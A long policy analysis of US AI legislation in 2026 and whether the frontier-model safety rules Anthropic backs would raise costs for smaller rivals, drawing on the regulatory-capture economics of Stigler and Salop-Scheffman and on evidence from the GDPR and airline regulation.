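Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted Congress to stop "saying the industry can do what it wants." In a Senate speech on September 15, she called for strong federal standards with independent testing. She also opposed a light-touch federal law that would override stronger state laws. She was not then part of the Cruz-Klobuchar-Thune negotiations, although she had given feedback earlier.

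Trahan also worried about secrecy. At an event in Washington called the Pro-Human AI Assembly, she said the FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Department responsible for AI safety, "out in the open where the public can see it," rather than bury it in the national security agencies. The other speakers ranged from Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. Some safety advocates and Democrats disliked the bill's three-year preemption of state laws. Trahan said the bill should "just be the start."

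Obernolte, her Republican cosponsor, spoke with the most urgency of the House Republicans. He told reporters that there had been "warning shots" and that he feared "a Chernobyl moment." Trump had called the danger a hoax and written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Obernolte defended the president by suggesting that Trump was really objecting to excessive regulation. That was a generous interpretation, but it allowed Obernolte to support both Trump and the bill.

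Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed requiring powerful frontier models to have a kill switch and giving the Department of Homeland Security the power to order a shutdown. Lieu also privately suggested to Democratic leaders that they create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House, according to Solender.

Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, took a position between these members and Johnson. He rejected Trump's description of the danger as a hoax but wanted the companies to regulate themselves first, in what he called "a kind of Manhattan Project." Congress could then turn some of their rules into law and set consequences for companies that broke them. Of these proposals, his would give the large developers the most direct influence over the law, because they would write the rules Congress started from. That makes the risk of capture greater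 than with Hawley's tests, although his proposal sounds less intrusive.

The closest overlap between the money and a particular bill involves Josh Gottheimer, the New Jersey Democrat whom Public First Action's campaign had praised. In September, he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, held a press conference to promote a bill on "rogue" AI agents. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards that let organizations identify every AI agent on their networks, check where it came from, monitor it and cut it off. Lawler said the bill wasn't about stopping AI.

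The campaign and the bill don't show that anyone bought influence. The campaign praised a position that Gottheimer already held, and Anthropic's money may not have paid for it. As Prior describes it, the bill would also be a poor way to suppress small developers, because its standards are meant to help organizations that have AI agents on their networks. Small companies that sell agents might have to do some extra work to make their products identifiable, but a hospital or bank would probably want that from its suppliers anyway.

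### The October letters

On October 5 Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei and accused Anthropic of being alarmist about AI. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Moreno thought it contradictory to invite ordinary Americans to share in its growth while warning that its technology might cause human extinction. He urged Amodei to talk more about how superintelligence could improve people's lives, strengthen national security and defend against attacks by AI. He wrote that dealing with the risks of frontier models did not require a pause or the loss of American leadership. Li Dan (2026) described the letter in a Chinese-language article for Wallstreetcn, based on a report by Axios.

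Moreno addressed Anthropic directly, but in Li's account he did not mention its political donations or its smaller rivals. He complained that its talk of extinction conflicts with selling shares. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings are a money grab, which assumes they make Anthropic more valuable. There is also little contradiction between the warnings and the sale, because a company that sells shares is supposed to tell investors what could go wrong.

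Li's article includes no reply from Anthropic. The company's closest answer to the wider suspicion was its July announcement of the second donation, which came before these exchanges. In it, Anthropic proposed powers that governments could use against Anthropic itself. That is some evidence of good faith, but the proposal leaves open what compliance would cost a smaller company.

On October 5, Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Blumenthal also wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials. They accused the administration of serving technology executives' interests and asked whether lobbying had changed its AI policy. Their letter, made public the next day, contains the most detailed allegation of influence by the companies, but that allegation is about weakening rules.

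The two senators wrote that the Office of the National Cyber Director had drafted a plan in May for a mandatory 60-day government evaluation of frontier models, followed by a 75-day trial with a limited group of users. The government could block a model if it found the risk unacceptable. Citing press reports, the senators said that executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, and that the administration then made the plan voluntary and reduced its scope. After Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk reportedly complained to Trump, the testing period shrank from 90 days to 30. The revised plan became Executive Order 14409 in June.

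If that account is right, Anthropic resisted a mandatory review in the spring and by July was asking for government power to block models. It may have changed its mind or objected only to the details, such as a process that could delay each new model by four and a half months. A less charitable explanation is that Anthropic prefers binding rules when it has helped to design them. The senators' account doesn't show which explanation is right, because they relied on secondhand reports and, as Li describes their letter, didn't say exactly what each company had opposed.

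Warren and Blumenthal's view complicates Knott's suspicion. Knott feared that large companies would use government to get more regulation, while the two senators thought the companies had used their access to get less. A company could do both by opposing rules that delay its own products and supporting rules that burden its rivals more. To show that Anthropic did both, a critic would need to compare the provisions it opposed with the ones it supported.

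The two Democrats asked for some of the documents that would make this possible: records of meetings and messages between companies and officials, successive drafts of the order, and the companies' answers to a 31-question survey that the cyber director's office had reportedly sent them. They also criticized a later White House agreement on superintelligence as industry-led self-regulation, with Zuckerberg in a central role. The administration had until October 19 to reply and to say whether it had consulted independent evaluators, consumer groups, operators of critical infrastructure or academics. Li's version of that list does not include small AI companies.

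## How can a safety rule favor a large company?

Brad Knott did not explain how an AI rule could suppress competition, but economists have spent decades studying how rules can do so, mostly in older industries such as oil, trucking and airlines. They have found that a company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more.

### Why a company might want regulation

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them and that it works mainly for their benefit. Established firms often gain more from the government's unique power to compel people than from a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. His example was the quota system for imported oil, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would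 have gained as much from $2.5 billion in cash, but existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refinery.

Economists now treat Stigler's article as the founding text on regulatory capture, although he never used that phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. He also overstated his case, which is the first of five core weaknesses listed in a fiftieth-anniversary critique in ProMarket. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes a milder version defended by Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, who accepts that a rule can do some good and still reduce competition. Drug companies must prove to the Food and Drug Administration that a new medicine is safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was supposed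 to make banks safer, but its costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

Peltzman's version is more useful for AI because a critic who relies on it does not have to show that the danger is imaginary or the rule useless.

### Raising rivals' costs

A company can try to drive out a smaller competitor by cutting its prices below cost, but it then loses money, often faster than the competitor does. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Salop and Scheffman described a cheaper method, which is to raise the competitor's costs. The large company can then raise its price or take customers immediately, even if the competitor survives. Their examples include exclusive contracts with suppliers, industry-wide wage agreements and government regulation. They noted that a firm might seek a costly regulation even if it had to comply too.

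They modeled a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. The strategy pays if it raises the price the dominant firm can charge by more than it raises that firm's average cost. This holds when

ΔAC / ΔMC < 1 / (1 + d / ((1 − m) × s))

Here ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, and ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' cost of producing one more unit. The dominant firm's market share is m. The elasticity d measures how much customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and the elasticity s measures how much more the small firms produce when it does.

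Suppose the dominant firm has half the market and both elasticities are 1. The right-hand side is then one third, so a rule that adds $3 to the small firms' cost per unit benefits the dominant firm if it adds less than $1 to that firm's own cost per unit. If customers are less sensitive to price, with d at 0.25, the limit rises to $2.

This formula covers costs that grow with output. An annual safety audit costs the same however many customers a developer serves, so it would not directly change the price of one more unit. It could still reduce competition by driving some firms out of the market or keeping others from entering. Salop and Scheffman mentioned this possibility, but Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs.

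In the same year, Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explained the politics of regulation in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. When he reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, he expected businesses to welcome his help against the expensive ones, but some were afraid he would succeed. He compared the alliances behind such rules to the support for laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, which gives the laws a public justification. Bootleggers want them because customers who cannot go to a bar will buy illegal liquor from them.

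In AI, the Baptists would be people who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be developers whose competitors suffer most from the rules. Anthropic could be both. Either way, a legislator can't tell from a developer's profits whether the fear of catastrophe is justified.

### Fixed compliance costs

Imagine a rule that costs every AI developer $5 million a year for audits, safety documents and staff to deal with the regulator.

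| Developer's yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | With an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| $50 million | 10% | nothing |

Without an exemption, the smallest developer pays a thousand times as large a share of its revenue as the largest. The largest developer would probably have more models to audit and so pay more, but its bill would have to reach $5 billion to equal the same share of revenue as the smallest developer's.

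The exemption fully protects the smallest developers, but companies that outgrow it face a sudden cost. A developer with $499 million in revenue pays nothing, while at $500 million it pays the full $5 million, or 1% of its revenue. If it makes ten cents of profit on each additional dollar of sales, it needs another $50 million in sales to recover that cost. That might discourage a slow-growing company, but it would hardly matter to a startup that expects to double its revenue within a year. Legislators could remove the jump by phasing in the duties.

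These conclusions depend on compliance costing $5 million. If it cost $50 million, the middle company would pay 8.3% of its revenue, and the exemption would do little to help the firms most likely to challenge the leaders.

### Licenses and delays

Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to control the entry of new firms. Licensing is the most direct way to do so. He cited an estimate that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had cut the rate of new bank openings by 60% through its power to decide which banks to insure.

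A review that every applicant eventually passes can also favor established companies, because waiting costs them less. Suppose a startup has $30 million in the bank, spends $3 million a month and has one product. A 90-day review uses up $9 million, or three of its ten remaining months of funding. A large developer waiting for the same approval can keep selling its existing models.

The conservative commentator Erick Erickson applied the idea to AI in a September column, The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), predicting that if Congress created an approval process based on model size, Anthropic would clear the threshold and startups would not. But a size threshold usually determines who has to apply. In that case, startups with smaller models would avoid the process, while Anthropic and its largest competitors would face the delay. Erickson's prediction would be right only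 if startups had to train very large models to compete, or if the threshold were low enough to include small ones.

### Liability

Large companies can pay a damages award from their own funds or buy insurance against it. A startup may be unable to find affordable insurance for a new risk. If customers or the law require that insurance, the startup cannot sell its product.

Erickson thinks liability would have the opposite effect. He argues that audits are a fixed cost that a startup cannot afford, while liability grows with what a product does and so would cost Anthropic more. This is reasonable for ordinary claims. A small company also cannot lose more than it has, so a billion-dollar judgment may be less of a threat to it than to a company that could pay. The risk to small firms is greatest where a law requires insurance or sets high minimum penalties.

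The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, has a penalty of this kind. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater (Johnson 2023, *Economic research on privacy regulation*). A company with €10 million in annual revenue could therefore be fined twice that amount. In practice, most of the 1,279 fines on a public list in September 2022 were €10,000 or less, and the seven largest all went to big technology companies. But a small firm deciding whether to enter the market has to consider the maximum as well as the usual fine.

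### Limits on open-weight models

Industries also try to restrict substitutes for their products. Stigler's simplest example was butter producers who wanted to suppress margarine. He studied a less obvious case in detail, the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads.

Texas and Louisiana allowed trucks to carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with trains. Across the 48 states, Stigler found that weight limits were higher where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads carried freight over longer distances (and so faced less competition from trucks), and where roads were better. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. The railroads' interests influenced the rules,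 but so did farmers' interests and public concern about damage to roads.

Companies can use open-weight models instead of Claude. A rule might require developers to monitor how people use a model and to withdraw it if it proved dangerous. A company that keeps its weights private could comply at moderate cost, but a developer that had already published them could not comply at all. Startups that had built products on open-weight models might then have to buy access from Anthropic or one of its large competitors. Erickson considers Meta's open models the most exposed and says they trail the best closed ones by about four months. As with the trucks, though, the restriction would also serve a public purpose.

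### Technical standards

Salop and Scheffman observed that a mandatory product standard can exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. The easiest way to do this is to make the firm's existing practice the standard. Yandle traced the method back to the London weavers. They obtained a provision in Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the kingdom to match the London dimensions, so only weavers elsewhere had to change their cloth.

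An AI law might leave the details of safety testing to a standards body. Large developers would have much of the expertise and could send staff to every meeting. They might sincerely recommend the tests they already run, but if the body adopted those tests, other companies would have to build their own testing systems from scratch.

A related complaint is about who does the testing. In his September essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators desks inside AI companies and named METR, an organization that tests AI models, as an example. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied that METR was too closely connected to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. If Sacks is right, METR might be lenient with Anthropic, and the public would lose the protection it expected. Smaller developers would be harmed only if METR were also stricter with them or charged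 fees they could not afford.

### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The GDPR took effect in May 2018 and gave economists an unusual chance to measure these effects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Stigler's theory to the law and finds that, although legislators wrote the GDPR to protect people's rights, its measured costs fell most heavily on small firms. The paper cites an estimate that the law cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1% and burdened smaller companies disproportionately.

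The most direct evidence on market concentration concerns the companies that supply websites with advertising, hosting and audience measurement. In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 websites during 2018, connecting as if from France. One week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so concentration rose by 17%, mostly because of Google and Facebook. One explanation is that websites trusted large suppliers to comply with the law and keep them out of legal trouble. This could happen even if large suppliers did no lobbying and had the same compliance costs as small ones.

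By the end of 2018 both changes had disappeared overall, but in advertising, where concentration had risen by 25.3%, it was still 6.3% above its earlier level. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, which may help explain why websites returned to their earlier practices. Johnson told AdExchanger that Google and Facebook gained relative to other suppliers but lost business in absolute terms (*Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds*).

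Small websites lost a larger share of their visits than large ones, and this difference lasted longer. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* (Miller, Skiera and Schmitt, 2024) compared traffic covered by the GDPR with traffic outside it on 6,387 popular websites. After 18 months, the smallest tenth of the websites had lost 21.49% of their weekly visits, and the largest tenth had lost 9.04%. About a quarter of all the websites had gained visits. Miller, Skiera and Schmitt attribute the losses partly to restrictions on using personal data to find new visitors. An AI safety rule would not necessarily have a similar effect, since it could impose paperwork on a small developer without limiting how it finds customers.

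The largest reported effect was on mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. Many of the missing apps would probably have had little value, but the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as sharply. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had developed.

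These figures come mainly from comparing the store before and after the law. Because the GDPR applies to any company that handles Europeans' data, the researchers could find few unaffected apps to use as a control group, and other changes in the app market may have contributed to the decline. Given the survey results, the law very likely had some effect. But the number of apps could fall without big companies gaining market share, and the headline figures do not separate large developers from small ones.

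Johnson reviewed the wider research and found that most studies report greater harm to smaller firms, but also warned about weak control groups and uneven enforcement. Overall, there is good evidence that a broad and complicated law can hurt small companies more, even if nobody designed it to. That evidence is a weaker guide to a law that exempts small companies, because the GDPR covers businesses of every size.

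### The airline regulator that admitted no one

The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided which American airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what prices. When Congress created this system in 1938, there were 16 major carriers, called "trunk" airlines, according to FindLaw. By 1974 mergers had reduced them to 11. The board admitted no new trunk airline in that time, though the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation* counts 79 companies that had applied since 1950.

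Passengers paid higher fares because airlines faced little competition. GAO, Congress's auditor, estimated in *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* (1977) what fares would have been if the trunk airlines had operated more like the less regulated carriers that flew only within California. Actual fares from 1969 to 1974 were 22% to 52% higher than the estimates, a difference of $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year. GAO called these numbers rough and acknowledged that cheaper flights would have been more crowded.

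The airlines did not keep all this money. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, found it strange that such a protected and fast-growing industry was not consistently very profitable. Kaplan and Dayton (1988), in *Policies for the Deregulated Airline Industry*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, explain that airlines that could not compete on price competed by offering more flights and better service, which raised their costs to the level of their fares. A rule can therefore keep out new companies and harm customers without making the established companies especially profitable.

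The CAB, a favorite example of regulatory capture that Erickson uses against Anthropic, is a poor model of a safety regulator. From 1958 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was responsible for airline safety, and it certified aircraft and pilots whether or not the CAB regulated the airline. When Congress ended the CAB's control over routes and fares in 1978, it left the FAA's powers alone. New airlines entered with lower costs and competed on price while still having to meet federal safety requirements. The airline case is therefore a warning about officials who can decide that a market has enough companies, but it also suggests that strict safety rules need not keep newcomers out.

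Deregulation did not permanently protect small airlines. By 1988 the largest carriers had a bigger share of traffic than ever, helped by hub airports, frequent flyer programs and their ownership of the reservation systems that travel agents used. Large AI developers could similarly use their computing power and customer relationships to dominate their market, with or without a safety law.

### When rules help smaller companies

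Salop and Scheffman's theory allows for rules that raise demand. Customers who trust a product more because of a rule may be better off even at a higher price. A small developer might gain the most because, unlike Anthropic, it lacks a reputation, and a hospital that has never heard of it could rely on a recognized safety test instead.

Some evidence suggests that data protection rules can support trade in this way. The EU lets companies send personal data more freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate. Johnson cites research linking that status to a 6% to 14% increase in digital trade, though the result depends largely on decisions about the United States. The GDPR also created business for companies that help others comply. By 2023 there were 368 privacy technology vendors, almost eight times as many as in 2017. Firms that test AI models might benefit similarly from safety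 rules, but that would not help a startup trying to compete with Claude.

Small companies can also have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government distributed the original oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler thought this pattern was typical of industries with many firms, because politicians respond to the number of firms as well as their size. Congress can also make competition an explicit goal. In its 1978 airline law, *Public Law 95-504*, Congress told regulators to encourage new carriers and strengthen small ones.

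### Testing an AI proposal

For a safety rule to give Anthropic an advantage over smaller developers, several things would have to be true:

- The rule reaches those developers, either directly or through something they depend on, such as open-weight models.
- It costs them more than it costs Anthropic in proportion to their revenue or funding, perhaps because Anthropic already does what the rule requires.
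- The difference is large enough to raise their prices, delay their products or keep some of them out of the market.
- Regulators enforce the rule, or developers and their customers expect them to.
- Smaller developers do not get a benefit of similar value, such as greater trust from customers.
- Enough of the lost business goes to Anthropic to cover what the rule costs it.

The last condition is harder to meet in AI than in Salop and Scheffman's model, which has a single dominant firm. If a rule drove a startup out of business, its customers could go to OpenAI or Google instead of Anthropic. Those companies would share the benefit of rules that Anthropic had paid to promote.

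## Would the rules Anthropic supports burden smaller rivals?

The rules that Anthropic has publicly supported would not apply to most small AI companies. California's frontier law and Anthropic's framework impose their main duties only on developers that train very large models and also have high revenue or spending. The FRONTIER Act in the House takes a similar approach. The burden would fall mainly on labs just large enough to be covered and on developers of very capable open-weight models, who could not carry out some of the duties.

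### California's SB 53

Anthropic supported SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety protocols. This duty applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. The operation count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, according to the definitions Counsel Stack reproduces. Frontier developers with less revenue have lighter duties, such as publishing a short report when they release a model.

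Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, wrote that Anthropic supported the revenue exemption to protect startups and had proposed an early version of it. A company that wanted to burden startups with paperwork would be unlikely to do that. He also wrote that Anthropic works with tens of thousands of startups and would gain nothing by damaging them. That is a good reason for Anthropic not to harm its customers, but it is weak evidence about how Anthropic would treat startups that train competing models.

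By then Anthropic was far above the threshold. Its annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, doubling about every three months. Losing the exemption would hardly matter to a lab growing that fast.

The state laws that passed also require little that leading developers were not already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with international rules and companies' voluntary policies, found that the strictest bills failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. That gives the leading developers a head start, although publishing a document costs little compared with training a frontier model.

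### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) went much further in June with its Advanced AI Framework. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

These developers would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a safety framework, certify each year that they had followed it, and issue a risk report at least every six months. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days, protect their models against theft by outsiders and employees, and regularly engage an independent evaluator. Anthropic offers legislators several ways to enforce these rules,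 including one that would let a government agency stop a developer from deploying more models until it corrected a violation.

The computing threshold alone would cover some fairly small companies. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^25 operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost $14 million, which a well-funded startup could afford. A run at California's threshold would cost about $140 million. Small developers would therefore depend on the revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's proposal for protection.

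Those tests might not be permanent. Anthropic expects dangerous models to become cheaper to train and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. It does not say whether the revenue and spending tests would remain. Without them, a startup that trained a sufficiently capable model would have the same duties as Anthropic. The agency would also review the criteria at least once a year, and the proposal does not bar it from lowering them.

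### The FRONTIER Act

Cybersecurity Dive reported that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft of the Great American AI Act defined a large frontier developer by annual revenue of more than $500 million. The law firm McGuireWoods thought the draft's mandatory duties would affect only a small number of leading developers (*The Great American AI Act*, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' narrower *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the sponsors introduced in July, replaced the $500 million test with three tiers.

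| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; register with the Commerce Department |
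| Very large | Has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Give a licensed evaluator continuing access, with a report at least every six months |

The revenue threshold for the middle tier is very low, at an average of less than $17 million a year. Almost any company able to spend $1 billion on AI would meet it, so membership in the tier depends on the spending test. The tier therefore includes well-funded labs that have hardly begun to sell anything, which California's main duties do not cover.

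The bill's sponsors say they considered startups. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Franklin said the bill covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models." That is true of the upper tiers, but the lowest tier has no revenue test. Suhas Subramanyam, an original cosponsor who later helped found the caucus for small AI businesses, called the bill "not perfect" but an important step, so at least one of those businesses' allies in Congress did not see it as a threat to them.

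This bill resembles Anthropic's framework, but Anthropic did not write it and may not support every provision. *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes policy groups and researchers but no AI company. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised the bill for focusing on a few companies and leaving "the rest of the ecosystem alone."

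Imaginary developers make the differences between the three sets of rules easier to see. Each one's yearly figures have stayed the same for three years, and all its revenue comes from AI.

| Developer | SB 53 | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small lab: 5 × 10^25 operations, $40 million revenue, $150 million AI spending | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Well-funded newcomer: 2 × 10^26 operations, $20 million revenue, $400 million AI spending | Lighter duties | Exempt | Large tier |
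| Efficient lab: 5 × 10^25 operations, $600 million revenue, $300 million AI spending | Exempt | All duties | Exempt |
| Mid-sized lab: 2 × 10^26 operations, $600 million revenue, $500 million AI spending | Main duties | All duties | Large tier |

Of the three proposals, Anthropic's is the most lenient toward the newcomer, the kind of company a dominant firm would most want to stop. It is also the strictest toward the efficient lab, which sells a lot of AI without a huge training run. So if Anthropic chose its thresholds to hurt challengers, it did so inconsistently.

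### Startups that build on other companies' models

A startup that sends its customers' questions to Claude and never trains a large model has no duties under any of these rules. The rules would affect it only through its supplier, Anthropic. If an audit costs Anthropic $50 million and its revenue is $50 billion, passing on the entire cost would raise prices by 0.1%. Competition from OpenAI and Google would make even that increase difficult unless their costs rose too.

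An interruption in access to a model would be more serious. In extreme cases, Anthropic's framework would let the government restrict access to a model already in use. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and that an order could be renewed only on a new finding. A startup that had built everything on the suspended model would have to switch suppliers quickly or stop operating. But the model's developer would lose far more revenue than the startup, so Anthropic is unlikely to gain an advantage this way.

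The House bill could cover startups that adapt open-weight models, because it counts computation from both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A startup might download a model that another developer trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, then fine-tune it for hospitals using a tiny fraction of that computation. If regulators attributed the original run to the startup, it would become a frontier developer and have to publish reports and disclose incidents.

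The sponsors probably don't intend that. The bill refers to changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model," which more naturally means that each company counts only its own computation. California's definition is clearer because it counts the computing power the person has used or intends to use. Congress could remove the doubt with one sentence, and small companies have good reason to ask for it because the bill's civil penalties run to $1 million a day for each violation.

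### Small developers below the thresholds

A small developer that trains its own models would usually be exempt as well. But startups dispute that revenue exemptions free them from compliance burdens, as Lawfare noted in a discussion of Amodei's advice to "intervene as surgically as possible." Lawfare recommended focusing less on any particular bill and more on what AI companies experience.

The startups could turn out to be right in several ways. A bank buying AI from a small developer might ask for the same risk report it gets from Anthropic, even if the law doesn't require one. Investors may want a company to prepare for duties it expects to have in two years. A startup would also need a lawyer to confirm that it was exempt, though this should be quick for most, since few small companies come near 10^26 operations.

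The FRONTIER Act offers some protection against its thresholds gradually covering more companies. The Commerce Department would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them, but only Congress could lower them. As chips improve and training becomes cheaper, more small companies will be able to train models with more than 10^26 operations, so the department's power to raise the thresholds could become important.

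The House bill's penalties would be harder on the small companies it covers than the penalties Anthropic proposes. The bill sets the same maximum, $1 million per violation per day, for every frontier developer. A violation lasting 30 days could cost a company with $50 million in annual revenue up to 60% of that revenue, while a company with $50 billion would risk 0.06%. Anthropic wants penalties to increase with a developer's worldwide revenue, which would hurt Anthropic more than a fixed maximum would and hurt smaller companies less. Anthropic's proposal would also allow 15 days for an incident report, compared with the bill's 72 hours. The extra time would help both Anthropic and small companies without lawyers on call.

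One part of Anthropic's framework might help large developers and hurt small ones. It would create channels for large developers to report distillation (training a model on another model's answers) to the government and to each other, which could close off a cheap way for small labs to catch up. The framework refers to *unauthorized* distillation *attacks*, which should leave out a startup that has a large developer's permission, though large developers write the terms that set out what they permit.

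### Labs near the thresholds

The charge against Anthropic is strongest for mid-sized labs, because its single-tier framework would give a lab that earns $600 million a year from AI the same duties as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would exempt that lab from the most intrusive duty, continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator, until it had passed $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

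Security could be the most expensive requirement. Anthropic wants protection "scaled to the consequences of compromise," so the level required would depend on how dangerous the model would be if stolen. A mid-sized lab with a model as capable as Claude would therefore need comparable protection but have less revenue to pay for it. A legislature could help competition by relaxing the requirement for smaller companies, but it would be accepting more risk, since a thief can do as much damage with a model from a small company as with the same model from a large one.

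Finding an evaluator could also be difficult. Anthropic acknowledges that no mature industry of independent evaluators exists, yet it would require developers to engage an evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. If only a handful of organizations qualified, the largest developers could hire them first and offer them the most work. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators with public money or from a common industry fund, and randomly assigning the best ones in high-stakes cases. A fund that charged developers in proportion to revenue would help mid-sized labs considerably, but Anthropic does not specify how to divide the cost.

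The House bill would create a different problem for a lab that suddenly entered the large tier. A lab that did so after the law's first year would have 90 days to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor and register. After that, it could not legally develop or operate a frontier model without registering and paying a fee. To register, it would only have to submit its names, addresses, major owners and contacts, even though the requirement sounds like a license. The safety framework and the audit would take much more work.

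When the framework appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The accusation is at least plausible for labs of this size, but the cost would have to be large enough to matter. A company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research could probably absorb $20 million for evaluators and reports, at most 2% of that budget. A government power to block its models would threaten the company more than the paperwork would.

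### Open-weight developers

Anthropic's framework does not exempt open-weight models from its duties for developers. The agency would have to hold all equally capable models to the same standards, but the effect of those standards would depend on how a developer distributes its model.

Suppose an evaluator tests two equally capable models, both with enough knowledge to help someone make a biological weapon. One developer keeps its model on its own computers and runs a filter that blocks dangerous requests. The other publishes its model's weights, and users can remove any safeguards that came with them. Under Anthropic's framework, the test is whether a model still poses a significant risk of catastrophe with its safeguards in place. The first model might pass and the second fail, so the government could let the first developer keep selling while stopping the second.

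This would give closed developers such as Anthropic an advantage, though it would also reflect a real difference in risk. The rule would affect only very capable models from developers above the revenue or spending threshold, so small open-weight developers would be exempt, as would Meta's less capable models if they passed the tests. But startups that build on the large developers' open models could lose access to new ones.

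The FRONTIER Act is somewhat more accommodating to developers that release their weights. Its cybersecurity duty covers only "nonpublic model weights," so a developer would not have to guard weights it had already released. Releasing weights could count as a substantial modification if it called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and the developer would then have to publish another report. An emergency order could stop a developer from distributing a model but could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

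Neither proposal would easily reach foreign developers. In July the Trump administration accused Moonshot, a Chinese developer, of distilling American models, but also defended open-weight AI. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), this distinction between distillation and open-weight AI could let the government act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting the open models that startups increasingly rely on. If strict rules applied only to American open-weight developers, those startups might switch to Chinese models, which would benefit neither Anthropic nor safety.

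In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only major company that had not directly signed a letter supporting open weights. Not signing is much weaker evidence that Anthropic wants to restrict open weights than asking for a ban would be, and its framework does not ask for one.

### Amodei's proposals of September and November

Amodei's later proposals are more ambitious and less precise about who would be exempt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access and asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.

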